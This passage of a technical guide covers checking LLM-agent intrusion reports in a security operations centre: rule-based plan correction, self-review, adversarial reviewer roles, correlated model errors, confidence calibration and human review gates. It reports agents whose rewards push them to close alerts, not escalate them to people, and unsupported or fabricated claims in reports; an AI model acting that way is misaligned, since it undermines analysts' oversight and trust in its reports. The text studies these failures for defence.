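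| Separate model | The conclusion and the evidence collected | A challenge or a verdict | Misreadings that both models share, and events nobody searched for |

### Fixed rules in SOCpilot

Fixed rules suit many of the checks described so far. For example, a program could reject any claim that cites a search that returned no results but gives no time range. Such a program would have rejected C5, the claim that no other host contacted the outside address, before anyone opened a log.

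Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, applied fixed rules to the next stage, the response plan that a model drafts for an incident. The model chooses from a catalogue of five actions, and the program checks its list against four rules:

- If the logs show a particular sign that an intruder has opened a remote command session, the plan must isolate the host from the network.
- The plan must collect forensic evidence from a host before restoring it.
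- Restoring a host needs approval.
- Isolating a host needs approval.

The program then corrects the plan and records which rule prompted each change. Suppose a model proposes only to restore FIN-07, which could erase upd.exe and the scheduled task. The program adds an evidence collection step before the restoration, then removes the restoration because nobody has approved it.

Barbieri and colleagues rejected putting the policy only in the prompt because this leaves no repeatable audit trail and the prompt's effect can change with each model version. They also rejected using a language model as judge because its verdicts can vary between runs and would need auditing too.

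Their results support the decision not to rely on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 drafted plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector SOC, with and without the rules in the prompt. Adding the rules raised the share of Claude's plans with a violation from 36 to 87 per cent, and lowered GPT-5.2's share only from 54 to 47 per cent. The researchers did not establish why the rules affected the models differently.

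Across the 800 plans, the program removed 466 unapproved actions, 431 restorations and 35 isolations. The other two rules never applied. No plan lost an action that the analysts had also taken, but this is weak evidence that the removals were harmless. The models had proposed exactly 431 restorations and 35 isolations that were missing from the analysts' records, so the program apparently removed only actions that could not count as a loss.

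The analysts' actions broke no rules, but the researchers had no approval logs and inferred the analysts' approvals from how they had matched tasks to the catalogue. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people comply better than models. Some of the models' violations are also debatable, since a model that proposes a restoration for an analyst to approve may be doing its job.

SOCpilot measures compliance with response policy, not whether the investigation reached the right conclusion. If the team relied on C5 and left HR-03 connected, its plan would still pass every rule as long as it called for collecting evidence from FILE-02 and isolating that machine with approval. A plan to isolate HR-03 without approval would fail, even if the intruder controlled HR-03.

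Some systems also use fixed rules to close alerts. *WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, describes an agent that first compares each alert with patterns that analysts have marked as harmless. In a trial with 60 alerts, the rules closed nine in about 0.1 seconds each, and analysts agreed with all nine decisions. Zane notes that such rules check only the alert's fields and can miss its context. For example, the same process on a server may be harmless on a workday and suspicious at the weekend.

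### Self-review on ALERT-BENCH

Self-review is easy to add because the model already has the alert and the search results, but it also has the reasoning that led to its first answer. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* measures two kinds of self-review on ALERT-BENCH, in which GPT-4.1 dismisses or escalates alerts. The real attacks among these alerts are mostly web scanning.

With Self-Refine, the model criticises its decision and can then revise it. With Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions to test the decision, answers them and decides again. Both made the results worse:

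| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Correct decisions broken | 79 | 132 |
| F1 before review | 0.665 | 0.669 |
| F1 after review | 0.550 | 0.371 |

Only about one in six of the review's changes was an improvement, so a SOC would have done better to keep the first decision.

Both reviews made the model escalate more harmless alerts and catch fewer attacks, so they did not simply make it more or less suspicious. After Self-Refine, the harmless alerts it escalated rose from 8 to 65, and the attacks it caught, calculated from the published F1 scores, fell from about 116 to about 110. After Chain-of-Verification, the attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67, and the harmless alerts it escalated, calculated the same way, rose from about 16 to about 69.

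Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving any new record, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it had already seen. The same could happen with C3, the claim that upd.exe stole passwords. If the agent rereads P2, it will see again that PowerShell wrote the file, but it won't learn whether the file ran.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites work from 2024 in which language models became less accurate when they corrected themselves without outside feedback. Another study it cites attributes the problem to the models' failure to detect their own errors.

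A model may review work slightly better in a new session, without the conversation that produced the work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, put 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, then had a model look for them. Review in a new session had an F1 score of 28.6 per cent. A single review in the original session scored 27.1 per cent, which was not significantly lower, and a second review there scored 21.7 per cent. These scores are all low, so even a model reviewing in a new session may miss many errors or report many false ones.

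### How AIDA separates the roles

The ALERT-BENCH researchers designed AIDA to keep the investigation separate from its review. GPT-4.1 plays three roles, the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge, and each role receives different information. An ordinary program, the Executor, runs the searches. An alert goes through these steps:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches.
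2. The Executor runs each search and adds the result to a ledger, noting whether the search returned records, found nothing or failed. The ledger is append-only, so later entries can't overwrite earlier ones.
3. The Strategist commits to a thesis, which states whether the alert is an attack or harmless and cites the supporting ledger entries.
4. The Adversary receives the alert, the thesis and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It checks that the evidence contains the facts in the thesis, then looks for contradictions and missing evidence. It can't run searches itself.
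5. The Judge reads the thesis, the Adversary's response and the evidence. It either decides or orders another round of searches for specific missing evidence. After three rounds it must decide.

The Judge has to apply a stricter standard to dismissals because people may never look at a closed alert again. It can escalate an alert if there is concrete evidence of malicious activity, which may be in the alert itself. To dismiss one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert, and a search that returns no results is not sufficient.

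In one example, the Strategist classified seven successful sign-ins to a mail account within three minutes as an attack. The Adversary pointed out that all seven came from one internal address, that there were no failed attempts, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same records. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert as harmless.

The same procedure could catch the error in C5. An Adversary that saw Q1's time range could object that the search stopped at 10:00, and the Judge could order a longer search, which would return N2. But if the Strategist had never searched j.ortega's earlier sign-ins, the Adversary would not see A1 and might not realise anything was missing.

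### What AIDA's second look contributed

On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA reached an F1 score of 0.958 and missed 7 of the 225 attacks, or 3.1 per cent. Direct-Prompt, the best of the simpler approaches, missed 40.4 per cent. AIDA sent 18.4 per cent of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the simpler approaches. Attacks made up 18.0 per cent of the sample, so AIDA's share was close to the minimum needed to catch every attack.

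The average cost was about $0.109 per alert, against $0.016 for the cheapest simpler approach, and an investigation took 12.7 seconds.

The Judge overruled the Strategist in 31 cases, all harmless alerts that the Strategist had called attacks. Without these corrections, AIDA would have made 43 false escalations instead of 12, and its F1 score would have been about 0.90, but it would have missed the same seven attacks. The improvement in catching attacks therefore came from the Strategist's investigation.

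The researchers also removed roles in a smaller test with 54 attacks and 246 harmless alerts. These counts follow from the published rates:

| Version | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts escalated | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 50 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| No Judge, Adversary decides | 51 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| No Adversary, Judge decides | 52 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
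| All three roles | 50 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the number of tokens is a rough guide to cost. Removing the Judge lowered the F1 score from 0.952 to 0.895, a statistically significant difference. But without the Judge, the Adversary makes the final decision, so the test mainly shows that the role that looks for faults shouldn't also decide.

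The full system's advantage over the Strategist alone and over the version without an Adversary was not statistically significant in either case. The version without an Adversary caught two more attacks than the full system and used less than half the tokens. A SOC might reasonably choose it if missing an attack is far worse than raising a false alarm.

The Strategist's instructions may explain much of its success. According to these instructions, the alert is often the only sign of a scanning attack, and finding no related events doesn't make the alert harmless. This advice fits the sample unusually well because nearly all the attacks in it are web scans. The researchers also adjusted the roles' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same simulated scenario. Giving Direct-Prompt the same advice would help show how much of AIDA's improvement comes from its structure.

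AIDA also did well in a second scenario with more varied attacks, catching 19 of 20 and wrongly escalating two of 317 harmless alerts. The researchers didn't run the simpler approaches there, so the result doesn't show how much the separate roles helped.

Further rounds are largely untested with GPT-4.1, because all 1,247 investigations ended in the first round. With GPT-OSS 120B, extra rounds corrected seven decisions and turned no correct ones wrong, but with Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 and turned 33 correct ones wrong. Overall F1 scores also varied by model, from 0.098 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.952 for Qwen3.5 9B.

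WARDEN instead gives its reviewer, called the challenger, the alert along with the investigator's steps and proposed verdict. In 35 reviews, the challenger changed four confidence scores and no verdicts. It may have accepted the investigator's reasoning too readily, or the verdicts may have needed no correction. The trial can't show which, because analysts chose the alerts and judged the results without an independent answer key. They rated only one of the 60 analyses as wrong, and 32 of the verdicts were simply requests for human review.

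WARDEN's investigator also decides when to call the challenger. Its instructions require a review for very severe alerts, for some types of attack such as ransomware, and when its confidence is between 30 and 70 out of 100. A confident mistake about any other alert can therefore go unreviewed. Ordinary software should select the cases for review, using criteria that the investigator can't affect.

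### Agreement between models that share errors

If two models accept a claim, a reviewer may feel safer than with one, but the second acceptance adds little if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model wrongly accepts a fraction *e* of unsupported claims, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The probability that both accept an unsupported claim is

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*)

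If each model accepts 10 per cent of unsupported claims and their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), 1 per cent of unsupported claims get past both. If *ρ* is 0.5, 5.5 per cent get past both, so the second model accepts more than half of the unsupported claims that the first one accepted.

ALERT-BENCH shows how much shared errors can matter. The five simpler approaches all used GPT-4.1, and all five missed the same 26 attacks. If their errors had been independent, with the same individual miss rates, all five would have missed fewer than ten of the same attacks. Despite its majority vote, Self-Consistency dismissed 54.2 per cent of attacks, more than Direct-Prompt did in a single investigation.

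At least one of the five approaches escalated 199 of the 225 attacks, while the best single approach caught only 134. A SOC could have caught those 199 by sending an analyst every alert that any approach escalated, but the analysts would also have received 143 false alarms. The SOC would also have had to run five investigations per alert.

Models from different companies may still make the same errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models agree on wrong answers more often when they share a developer or basic design, but also when both are more accurate. A SOC that replaces two weak models with two strong ones may therefore get fewer errors in total, but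 a larger proportion of them may be shared by both models.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models did worse than the best single model, answering 84.3 per cent of questions correctly against 90.5 per cent. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

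These tests used forecasts and set questions, so their figures don't measure how often models make the same errors in intrusion reports. Models can also agree on a wrong answer because it is attractive rather than because the models are alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the agreement between two models with how often other models choose the same wrong answer.

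Either cause makes agreement between models a less reliable check on an intrusion report. In AuditBench, a scheduled task named "clear_logs" misled both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two models could likewise accept C3 because upd.exe, written by PowerShell, resembles malware in many published reports. Missing evidence can have the same effect. In the study by Yun and colleagues, both models guessed what a citation label meant when they had no binding table.

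Separate roles don't help if they all depend on the same incomplete search. When AIDA missed the folder-guessing attack in the second scenario, the Adversary and the Judge both accepted the Strategist's conclusion.

A reviewer can get more independence by checking the claim against a different source of evidence. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), models that investigated threats became much less accurate when one of their four detectors was corrupted. Checking the detectors' claims against evidence that the detectors couldn't influence recovered most of the lost accuracy. But when that evidence was unreliable, the method repeated the errors in that evidence.

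For C5, the reviewer could check whether the company's firewall logged other connections to 198.51.100.23. If the firewall sends its log directly to the SIEM, a fault in collecting data for the network table would not affect that log. A second model that reads the same table would still be using the faulty data.

A SOC should also measure how often its model reviewer catches false claims. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) counts a passed check as evidence only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing it. To estimate that chance, the SOC can plant errors in old reports and count how many the reviewer catches. For example, it can change "212 MB" to "412 MB" or remove the time limit from a claim that cites an empty search.

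Suppose 80 per cent of claims are supported before review, and the reviewer accepts 95 per cent of supported claims. If it accepts 60 per cent of unsupported ones, an accepted claim has an 86 per cent chance of being supported, so the review adds little. If it accepts only 10 per cent of unsupported claims, that chance rises to 97 per cent. The SOC should measure these rates separately for each kind of error, because a reviewer that detects altered numbers may still accept an unsupported claim like C3, in which every value is correct.

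## What a confidence statement tells the reviewer

Many agents attach a confidence level to their conclusions, such as "high" or 0.9. A reviewer who is short of time may want to check only the low-confidence claims. Whether that is safe depends on what the confidence level means and how often claims with that level have been right before.

### Three meanings of confidence

A report may use "confidence" to mean the probability that a claim is true, the strength of the evidence behind it, or a score that the model produced.

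Probability and strength of evidence can differ widely. Real attacks are so rare among alerts that an analyst could call an unopened alert almost certainly harmless without any evidence about that alert.

US intelligence agencies have a published rule for keeping the two apart. It is in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. The National Intelligence University notes that several earlier intelligence estimates, including the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, used confidence terms without explaining them. In 2004 Congress passed a law requiring evaluators to check how analysts express uncertainty. ODNI established the standards in 2007 and last approved them in June 2023, according to the US government web page *IC Analytic Standards*.

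The directive gives each term for likelihood a range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the directive, confidence refers to the basis for a judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could confuse them. An agent following this rule could rewrite C6, the phishing email claim, as: "The intruder likely entered through a phishing email. Confidence in this judgement is low, because the agent did not search the mail logs." The reviewer can also see from the second sentence that searching the mail logs would help.

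A model's score is harder to interpret. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to obtain one. The model can write a number when asked, or software can read the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Software can also run the model several times and count how often the answers agree, or another model can be trained to predict whether the answer is correct. These methods can give different numbers for the same claim. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, AIDA's Strategist uses the first method, writing a number between 0 and 1 that the Judge receives with the thesis. Before a SOC can use such a number as a probability, it has to compare past scores with whether the claims turned out to be true.

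### Calibration and the Brier score

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims that prove correct. If an agent states 90 per cent confidence in each of 200 claims and 150 are correct, the share correct is 75 per cent and the gap is 15 percentage points. When an agent uses several confidence values, researchers usually group claims with similar values and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. They call this average the expected calibration error.

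The *Brier score* measures the error for each claim. Let *p*ᵢ be the stated probability of claim *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the claim is correct and 0 if it is not. For *N* claims, the mean score is

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, the agent stated 90 per cent confidence in each of 200 claims, of which 150 were correct. Each correct claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the mean is (150 × 0.01 + 50 × 0.81) ÷ 200 = 0.21. If the agent had stated 75 per cent for every claim, the mean would have been 0.1875 and the calibration gap would have been zero, because 75 per cent of the claims were correct.

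But a reviewer who sees 75 per cent beside all 200 claims still has no idea which 50 are wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to separate these two qualities by splitting the Brier score into three parts. Group the claims by stated probability. For group *k*, let *n*ₖ be the number of claims, *c*ₖ the stated probability and *a*ₖ the share correct, and let *a* be the share correct overall. Then

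Brier = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*c*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part, called reliability, is zero for a perfectly calibrated agent. The second, resolution, is larger when the scores separate claims that are usually right from claims that are often wrong. The third depends only on how many claims are correct overall. For the agent that always states 90 per cent, the parts are 0.0225, 0 and 0.1875, which give 0.21. Changing every score to 75 per cent reduces reliability to zero but leaves resolution at zero.

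This table adds a third agent that is also right about 150 of 200 claims but gives them two different scores:

| Stated confidence | Calibration gap | Brier score | Wrong claims found by checking the 50 lowest-scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all 200 | 15 points | 0.21 | 12.5 on average, since the scores are tied |
| 75% for all 200 | 0 | 0.1875 | 12.5 on average, since the scores are tied |
| 90% for 150 (135 correct), 30% for 50 (15 correct) | 0 | 0.12 | 35 |

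The third agent's scores would save a reviewer a lot of work. But it gave the same 90 per cent confidence to 135 correct claims and 15 wrong ones, and a reviewer can tell them apart only by checking the evidence.

A SOC also needs enough claims to measure calibration. With 200 claims, the margin of error on a 75 per cent share is about 6 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With 20 claims, the margin is about 19 points. Both figures assume independent errors, but claims from the same report often fail together, so the real margins are probably wider.

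### Measurements from log analysis and alert triage

Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, studied models that classify sequences of system log entries as normal or abnormal. Besides the usual calibration measures, they calculated the models' average confidence in their wrong classifications. In one test, accuracy was above 99.9 per cent and both the calibration error and the Brier score were very small, yet average confidence in the wrong classifications rose from 0.90 to nearly 0.99 as model size increased.

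In a hypothetical case where a model assigns a confidence of 0.99 to each of 10,000 classifications and 10 are wrong, the calibration gap is only 0.9 percentage points and the Brier score is about 0.001, but all ten errors have a confidence of 0.99. High confidence in errors therefore doesn't prove poor calibration, but a reviewer can't find those errors by looking for low scores. The models in the study were often more than 90 per cent confident when they classified abnormal logs as normal and much less confident when they made the opposite mistake, which is the reverse of what a SOC would prefer.

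Khanna and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike measured confidence on real Windows alerts that people had labelled. Their model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. That reasoning usually settles the answer, so the model assigns a probability close to 1 to the final word, "malicious" or "benign", whether the verdict is right or wrong. Asking an untrained model to judge the verdict didn't help either, because its scores clustered around 0.73 and no useful threshold existed.

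The researchers then trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and to estimate whether the verdict was correct. Using two weeks of alerts, they chose a threshold above which 98.0 per cent of "benign" verdicts were right, the level at which analysts were comfortable closing alerts automatically. On the following week's alerts, only 90.8 per cent were right. Some decline was likely, since the researchers had chosen both the model version and the threshold on the earlier alerts. For "malicious" verdicts, accuracy barely changed, from 99.0 to 98.9 per cent. A simpler model that gave only a label stayed above 98 per cent for benign verdicts too, but its high-confidence verdicts covered 21.8 per cent of the harmless alerts, against 64.8 per cent for the reasoning system.

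A model can also state a confidence score simply because it learned that value in training. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested alert triage in a simulated company. The small models that Canale trained stated a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, because every training example had contained that value. In the full system, 25 detected attacks depended on the model's verdict. Although both models always stated 0.9, one trained for a single pass over the examples removed 15 of these attacks from the analysts' queue, while one trained for two passes removed none.

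A confidence rule was more useful with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an untrained commercial model. Without the rule, the model would have closed 31 of 59 alerts that showed attack activity. Canale allowed it to close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9 and a separate risk score was below 0.9. This kept 14 of the 31 open, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 7.3 a day. Because the rule combines the two scores, the result doesn't show how much the model's confidence contributed.

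*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), a study of incident response, uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean restraint in taking action. Four models each handled 40 simulated incidents and could isolate machines, block domains or reset accounts. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they also took at least one wrong action in 45 to 82.5 per cent of incidents, depending on the model. These figures don't measure whether a model's stated probabilities are accurate.

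None of these studies measures calibration for the individual claims in an intrusion report. The nearest comparison from outside incident investigation may be *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026), which counts how often a model rates its own insecure code as at least 80 per cent likely to be secure. A review rule based on confidence would let such code through. The three models in the study were consistently overconfident, and adjusting the setting that controls output variety made little difference.

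A SOC can test its own agent's confidence statements by saving the stated confidence of each claim before review and comparing it with the reviewer's verdict. The results of Khanna and colleagues suggest repeating this test regularly, since a confidence threshold can become unreliable within weeks.

### One score for the whole case

Eilertsen and colleagues' workflow gives a single confidence score for its summary of the investigation. Such a score can hide a weak claim among strong ones. Suppose the agent in the invented incident had given these probabilities:

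| Claim | Agent's probability | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| C1, Word started PowerShell | 99% | P1 records it |
| C2, task created to run upd.exe | 99% | T1 records it |
| C3, upd.exe stole passwords | 80% | P2 shows only that the file was written |
| C4, payroll files stolen | 85% | N1 shows only a transfer of 212 MB |
| C5, no other host contacted the address | 90% | N2 refutes it |
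| C6, entry through a phishing email | 80% | No citation |

The average of the six values, 89 per cent, overstates the probability that the whole report is correct, because that requires all six claims to be true. If the claims were independent, that probability would be the product of the six values, about 48 per cent. They are probably not independent, but the agent's figures still limit the probability to between 33 and 80 per cent. It can't exceed the probability of the least likely claim, and it can't be lower than 100 per cent minus the sum of the six chances of error (1 + 1 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 20 = 67).

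These calculations accept the agent's numbers, which may be as wrong as the 90 per cent for C5.

Different decisions also depend on different claims. Responders who isolate FIN-07 can rely on C1 and C2, and an error in C6 would make little difference to them. Responders who leave HR-03 connected are relying on C5, which is false. They can't tell that from an overall confidence of 89 per cent, but separate confidence values for each claim, with the evidence beside them, would at least help them see which claims to check.

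### Abstention and low confidence

A probability of 50 per cent can mean that the agent found good evidence on both sides or that it found nothing relevant. For example, the agent might investigate A1, the sign-in from an unfamiliar address, and learn that j.ortega was travelling that day but the address belongs to a provider in another country. "Roughly even chance" could then be a fair assessment of whether j.ortega made the sign-in. For C6, the agent has not searched the mail logs, so it should abstain and name the logs it needs.

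If the report records 0.5 both when evidence conflicts and when it is missing, the reviewer can't tell whether to weigh the evidence or request a search. A separate field for abstention solves this. It also lets a SOC count justified abstentions, as Yun and colleagues did, without treating them as wrong answers or as guesses at 50 per cent.

Software can't safely rely on a model to abstain when its confidence is low. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine and an abstention scores zero, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above 90 per cent. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested models on general question sets while raising the penalty for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence and its calibration stayed about the same, which was reasonable because the questions had not become harder. But the models failed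 to abstain as the penalty rose, even though they could have used their stated confidence to decide when to.

Training can also discourage a model from leaving a decision to a person. In one of Canale's experiments, the model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an attack to a person earned 0.5, and sending a false alarm earned nothing. If the probability of an attack is *p*, closing the alert earns 1 − 2*p* on average and sending it to a person earns 0.5*p*, so closing earns more whenever *p* is below 0.4. A model that had learned to maximise this score perfectly would close an alert that had a 39 per cent chance of being an attack.

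Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts from attack types not seen in training. In six training runs, the figure rose to between 43 and 86 per cent. Canale suggests that the reward caused the rise but couldn't test this directly, because the model gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, which didn't reveal its estimate of the chance of an attack.

### How ANCHOR decides what to remember

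Confidence can also affect an investigation before anyone reads the report. Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, describe ANCHOR, a system that investigates attacks spread over hours or days. It keeps a running case record, called the Attack-Tracking Cache, which the model reads when it judges later evidence. A wrong entry could therefore lead to further errors, so ANCHOR restricts what enters the record:

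1. Software selects unusual activity in 15-minute periods and divides it into fragments, each centred on one running program.
2. A language model compares the fragment with normal activity on that system, a list of high-risk file operations and the existing case record. It labels the fragment "likely benign", "suspicious" or "highly suspicious".
3. If the label is "suspicious", the software looks up the normal behaviour of each program, file and network address in the fragment. If any of them has no record of normal behaviour, the software changes the label to "highly suspicious". Otherwise, the model judges the fragment again with the added information.
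4. Only "highly suspicious" fragments enter the case record.

Zheng and colleagues call this a confidence gate, but it uses a label rather than a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. The printed prompt doesn't define how much evidence separates "suspicious" from "highly suspicious". It also allows the label "uncertain", and the gate leaves fragments with that label out of the record along with the harmless ones. A reviewer would need to see the uncertain fragments separately to know what the model could not classify.

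The third step filtered out several false leads in the paper's tests. The model first labelled the use of vmstat, an ordinary monitoring tool, as suspicious, but changed the label to "likely benign" after comparing it with that system's normal use of the tool. The automatic upgrade is riskier because a newly installed program has no record of normal behaviour either. In the invented incident, a fragment containing upd.exe would enter the case record as soon as the model labelled it suspicious, even if the file were a legitimate update.

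Zheng and colleagues tested the parts of ANCHOR on one dataset, a simulated attack on a FreeBSD computer with 16 known indicators of compromise. With only the selected evidence, the system found 7 of the 16 and assigned 2 to the correct stage of the attack. The full system found 14 and assigned 6 correctly. Adding information about how programs normally interact with each other and with the network produced the largest single gain in indicators found, and adding the case record improved the results further. But the researchers added the record and its gate together and didn't test a version that admits every fragment, so whether the gate itself helped is unknown.

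The gate also seems to admit some ordinary activity. In another dataset, it admitted evidence from 14 of the 23 periods ANCHOR had selected, but only 12 periods in the whole test were labelled as attacks, so at least two of the 14 contained no attack unless the labels are incomplete. A reviewer of an ANCHOR report should check the log records behind a "highly suspicious" entry before relying on it, especially if later conclusions refer to it.

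## Human review: what to check first and when to require approval

An agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its claims are wrong. A reviewer who is short of time can instead decide where to start by considering how much work each check will take and how much damage the claim would do if it were wrong. The reviewer can usually estimate both before checking.

### How much work each check takes

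Some claims need only one record. Others need several sources, or knowledge that no log contains.

| Check | What the reviewer does | Where the invented report needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | Opens the cited record and compares it with the claim | C1, C2 and the 212 MB in C4 |
| Rerun a query | Runs the saved search again, over the same period or a longer one | C5, as a first step |
| Compare sources | Looks in several logs for records of the same event | C3, "payroll" in C4 and the email in C6 |
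| Judge intent or cause | Rules out other explanations, often by asking someone who knows the system | "Stolen" in C4 and "entered through" in C6 |
| Establish absence | Confirms that the logs would hold a record if the event had happened | C5, if the rerun finds nothing |

A lookup takes about a minute, and a program can do most of it. A rerun takes a few minutes if the saved entry is complete. Comparing sources takes longer because the reviewer may need logs that another team controls.

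Judging intent often requires knowing how the company works. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) quotes a SOC manager whose language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups. The model had no information about the backup schedule, and without it, large, encrypted transfers at night looked like data theft. The transfer in N1 could have an equally ordinary cause. Phoning whoever runs FILE-02 may be the quickest way to find out.

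Establishing absence takes the most work because the reviewer has to apply the coverage test to every relevant source. Looking for a counterexample first makes sense, since the longer version of Q1 finds N2 within minutes.

### How much harm an error would do

The harm from a false claim depends on what people will do if they believe it. If they believe C5, they will leave HR-03 connected. If they believe C6, they may block an email sender and warn staff about attachments while an intruder who already had j.ortega's password keeps using it. If C4 is wrong, the company could tell its employees that someone had stolen their payroll data when the transfer was a backup.

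C3 is different because if upd.exe did not steal any passwords, acting on the finding only means resetting a few unnecessarily. Wrongly rejecting C3 would be much worse, because stolen passwords would remain valid. Responders can therefore reset the passwords used on FIN-07 straight away and review the evidence for C3 later.

A reviewer can combine effort and harm in one number. For claim *i*, let *q*ᵢ be the chance that it is wrong, *h*ᵢ the harm if it is, and *t*ᵢ the minutes needed to check it. To prevent as much harm as possible early in the review, the reviewer should check claims in descending order of

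*q*ᵢ*h*ᵢ ÷ *t*ᵢ

This table uses invented values. The reviewer assumes a 2 per cent chance of error where the cited record appears to state the claim, and 50 per cent otherwise. Harm ranges from 0 to 10.

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm | Minutes | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5, no other host contacted the address | 50% | 10 | 5 | 1.00 |
| C6, entry through a phishing email | 50% | 6 | 15 | 0.20 |
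| C4, payroll files stolen | 50% | 8 | 30 | 0.13 |
| C3, passwords stolen | 50% | 2 | 20 | 0.05 |
| C1, Word started PowerShell | 2% | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |
| C2, task created to run upd.exe | 2% | 2 | 1 | 0.04 |

If each check catches any error in its claim, a reviewer who follows this order will cover C5 and C6 in 20 minutes, and these account for 61 per cent of the expected harm. A reviewer who follows the report's order will still be working on C3 after 20 minutes and will have covered less than 1 per cent of the expected harm.

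The estimates can be rough. C5 would stay first even if its check took 20 minutes, although C4 would move ahead of C6 if C4's check took less than 20 minutes. The formula treats the claims as unrelated, but if P1 did not exist, every other citation in the report would become suspect, so a reviewer might spend the first two minutes on C1 and C2 anyway.

### What a random sample misses

Reviewers sometimes check a few claims at random and accept the report if they find no errors. This works badly when only a few claims are wrong. Suppose a report has 40 claims, two of them fabricated, and the reviewer checks 10. The first fabricated claim has a 30 in 40 chance of being outside the sample. If it is, the second has a 29 in 39 chance of being outside too. The probability of missing both is therefore

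(30 ÷ 40) × (29 ÷ 39) ≈ 0.56

The reviewer is more likely to miss both fabricated claims than to find even one. Larger samples help slowly:

| Claims checked, out of 40 | Misses both | Finds one | Finds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| 20 | 24% | 51% | 24% |
| 30 | 6% | 38% | 56% |

The reviewer would have to check 31 of the 40 claims to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fabricated claim. A clean sample of 10 is weak evidence about the rest of the report. Even if nine of the 40 claims were fabricated, a sample of 10 would miss all nine about 5 per cent of the time.

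The reviewer is more likely to catch a fabricated claim by sampling from a smaller, riskier group. Suppose 15 of the claims cite no record or need several, and both fabricated claims are among them. A reviewer who checks 10 of those 15 at random will miss both only about 10 per cent of the time. A program can check all 40 citations for invented values and sources, which leaves the reviewer more time for claims that need judgement.

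Random samples are more useful for measuring an agent's error rate than for approving a single report. If a SOC checks 10 random claims from each of 30 reports and finds that 5 per cent are unsupported, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat more if errors cluster within reports. A few random checks are still worthwhile in each review because the reviewer may have ranked the claims badly.

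### Where to put a review gate

A *review gate* is a point where work stops until a named person checks and approves it. An investigation has three obvious places for one, and the reviewer needs different information at each.

| Gate | What the reviewer must see | What the reviewer must record | What delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before someone closes a case | The alert, the retrieved records, all empty or failed searches, and the proposed harmless explanation | Their own verdict, the reason and the records they opened | Analysts' time, while other alerts wait |
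| Before someone disables a host or account | The claims that justify the action, their evidence, and what else depends on that host or account | Who approved the action, when it expires and how to reverse it | More time for the intruder |
| Before the report leaves the organisation | The final text, with the evidence and any open question for each claim | The approved version, the changes made and the approver's name | Customers and regulators wait, and a legal deadline may pass |

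Intruders can influence some of the text in the evidence, so the reviewer at every approval gate needs to be able to see exactly what the model read.

**Closing a case**  
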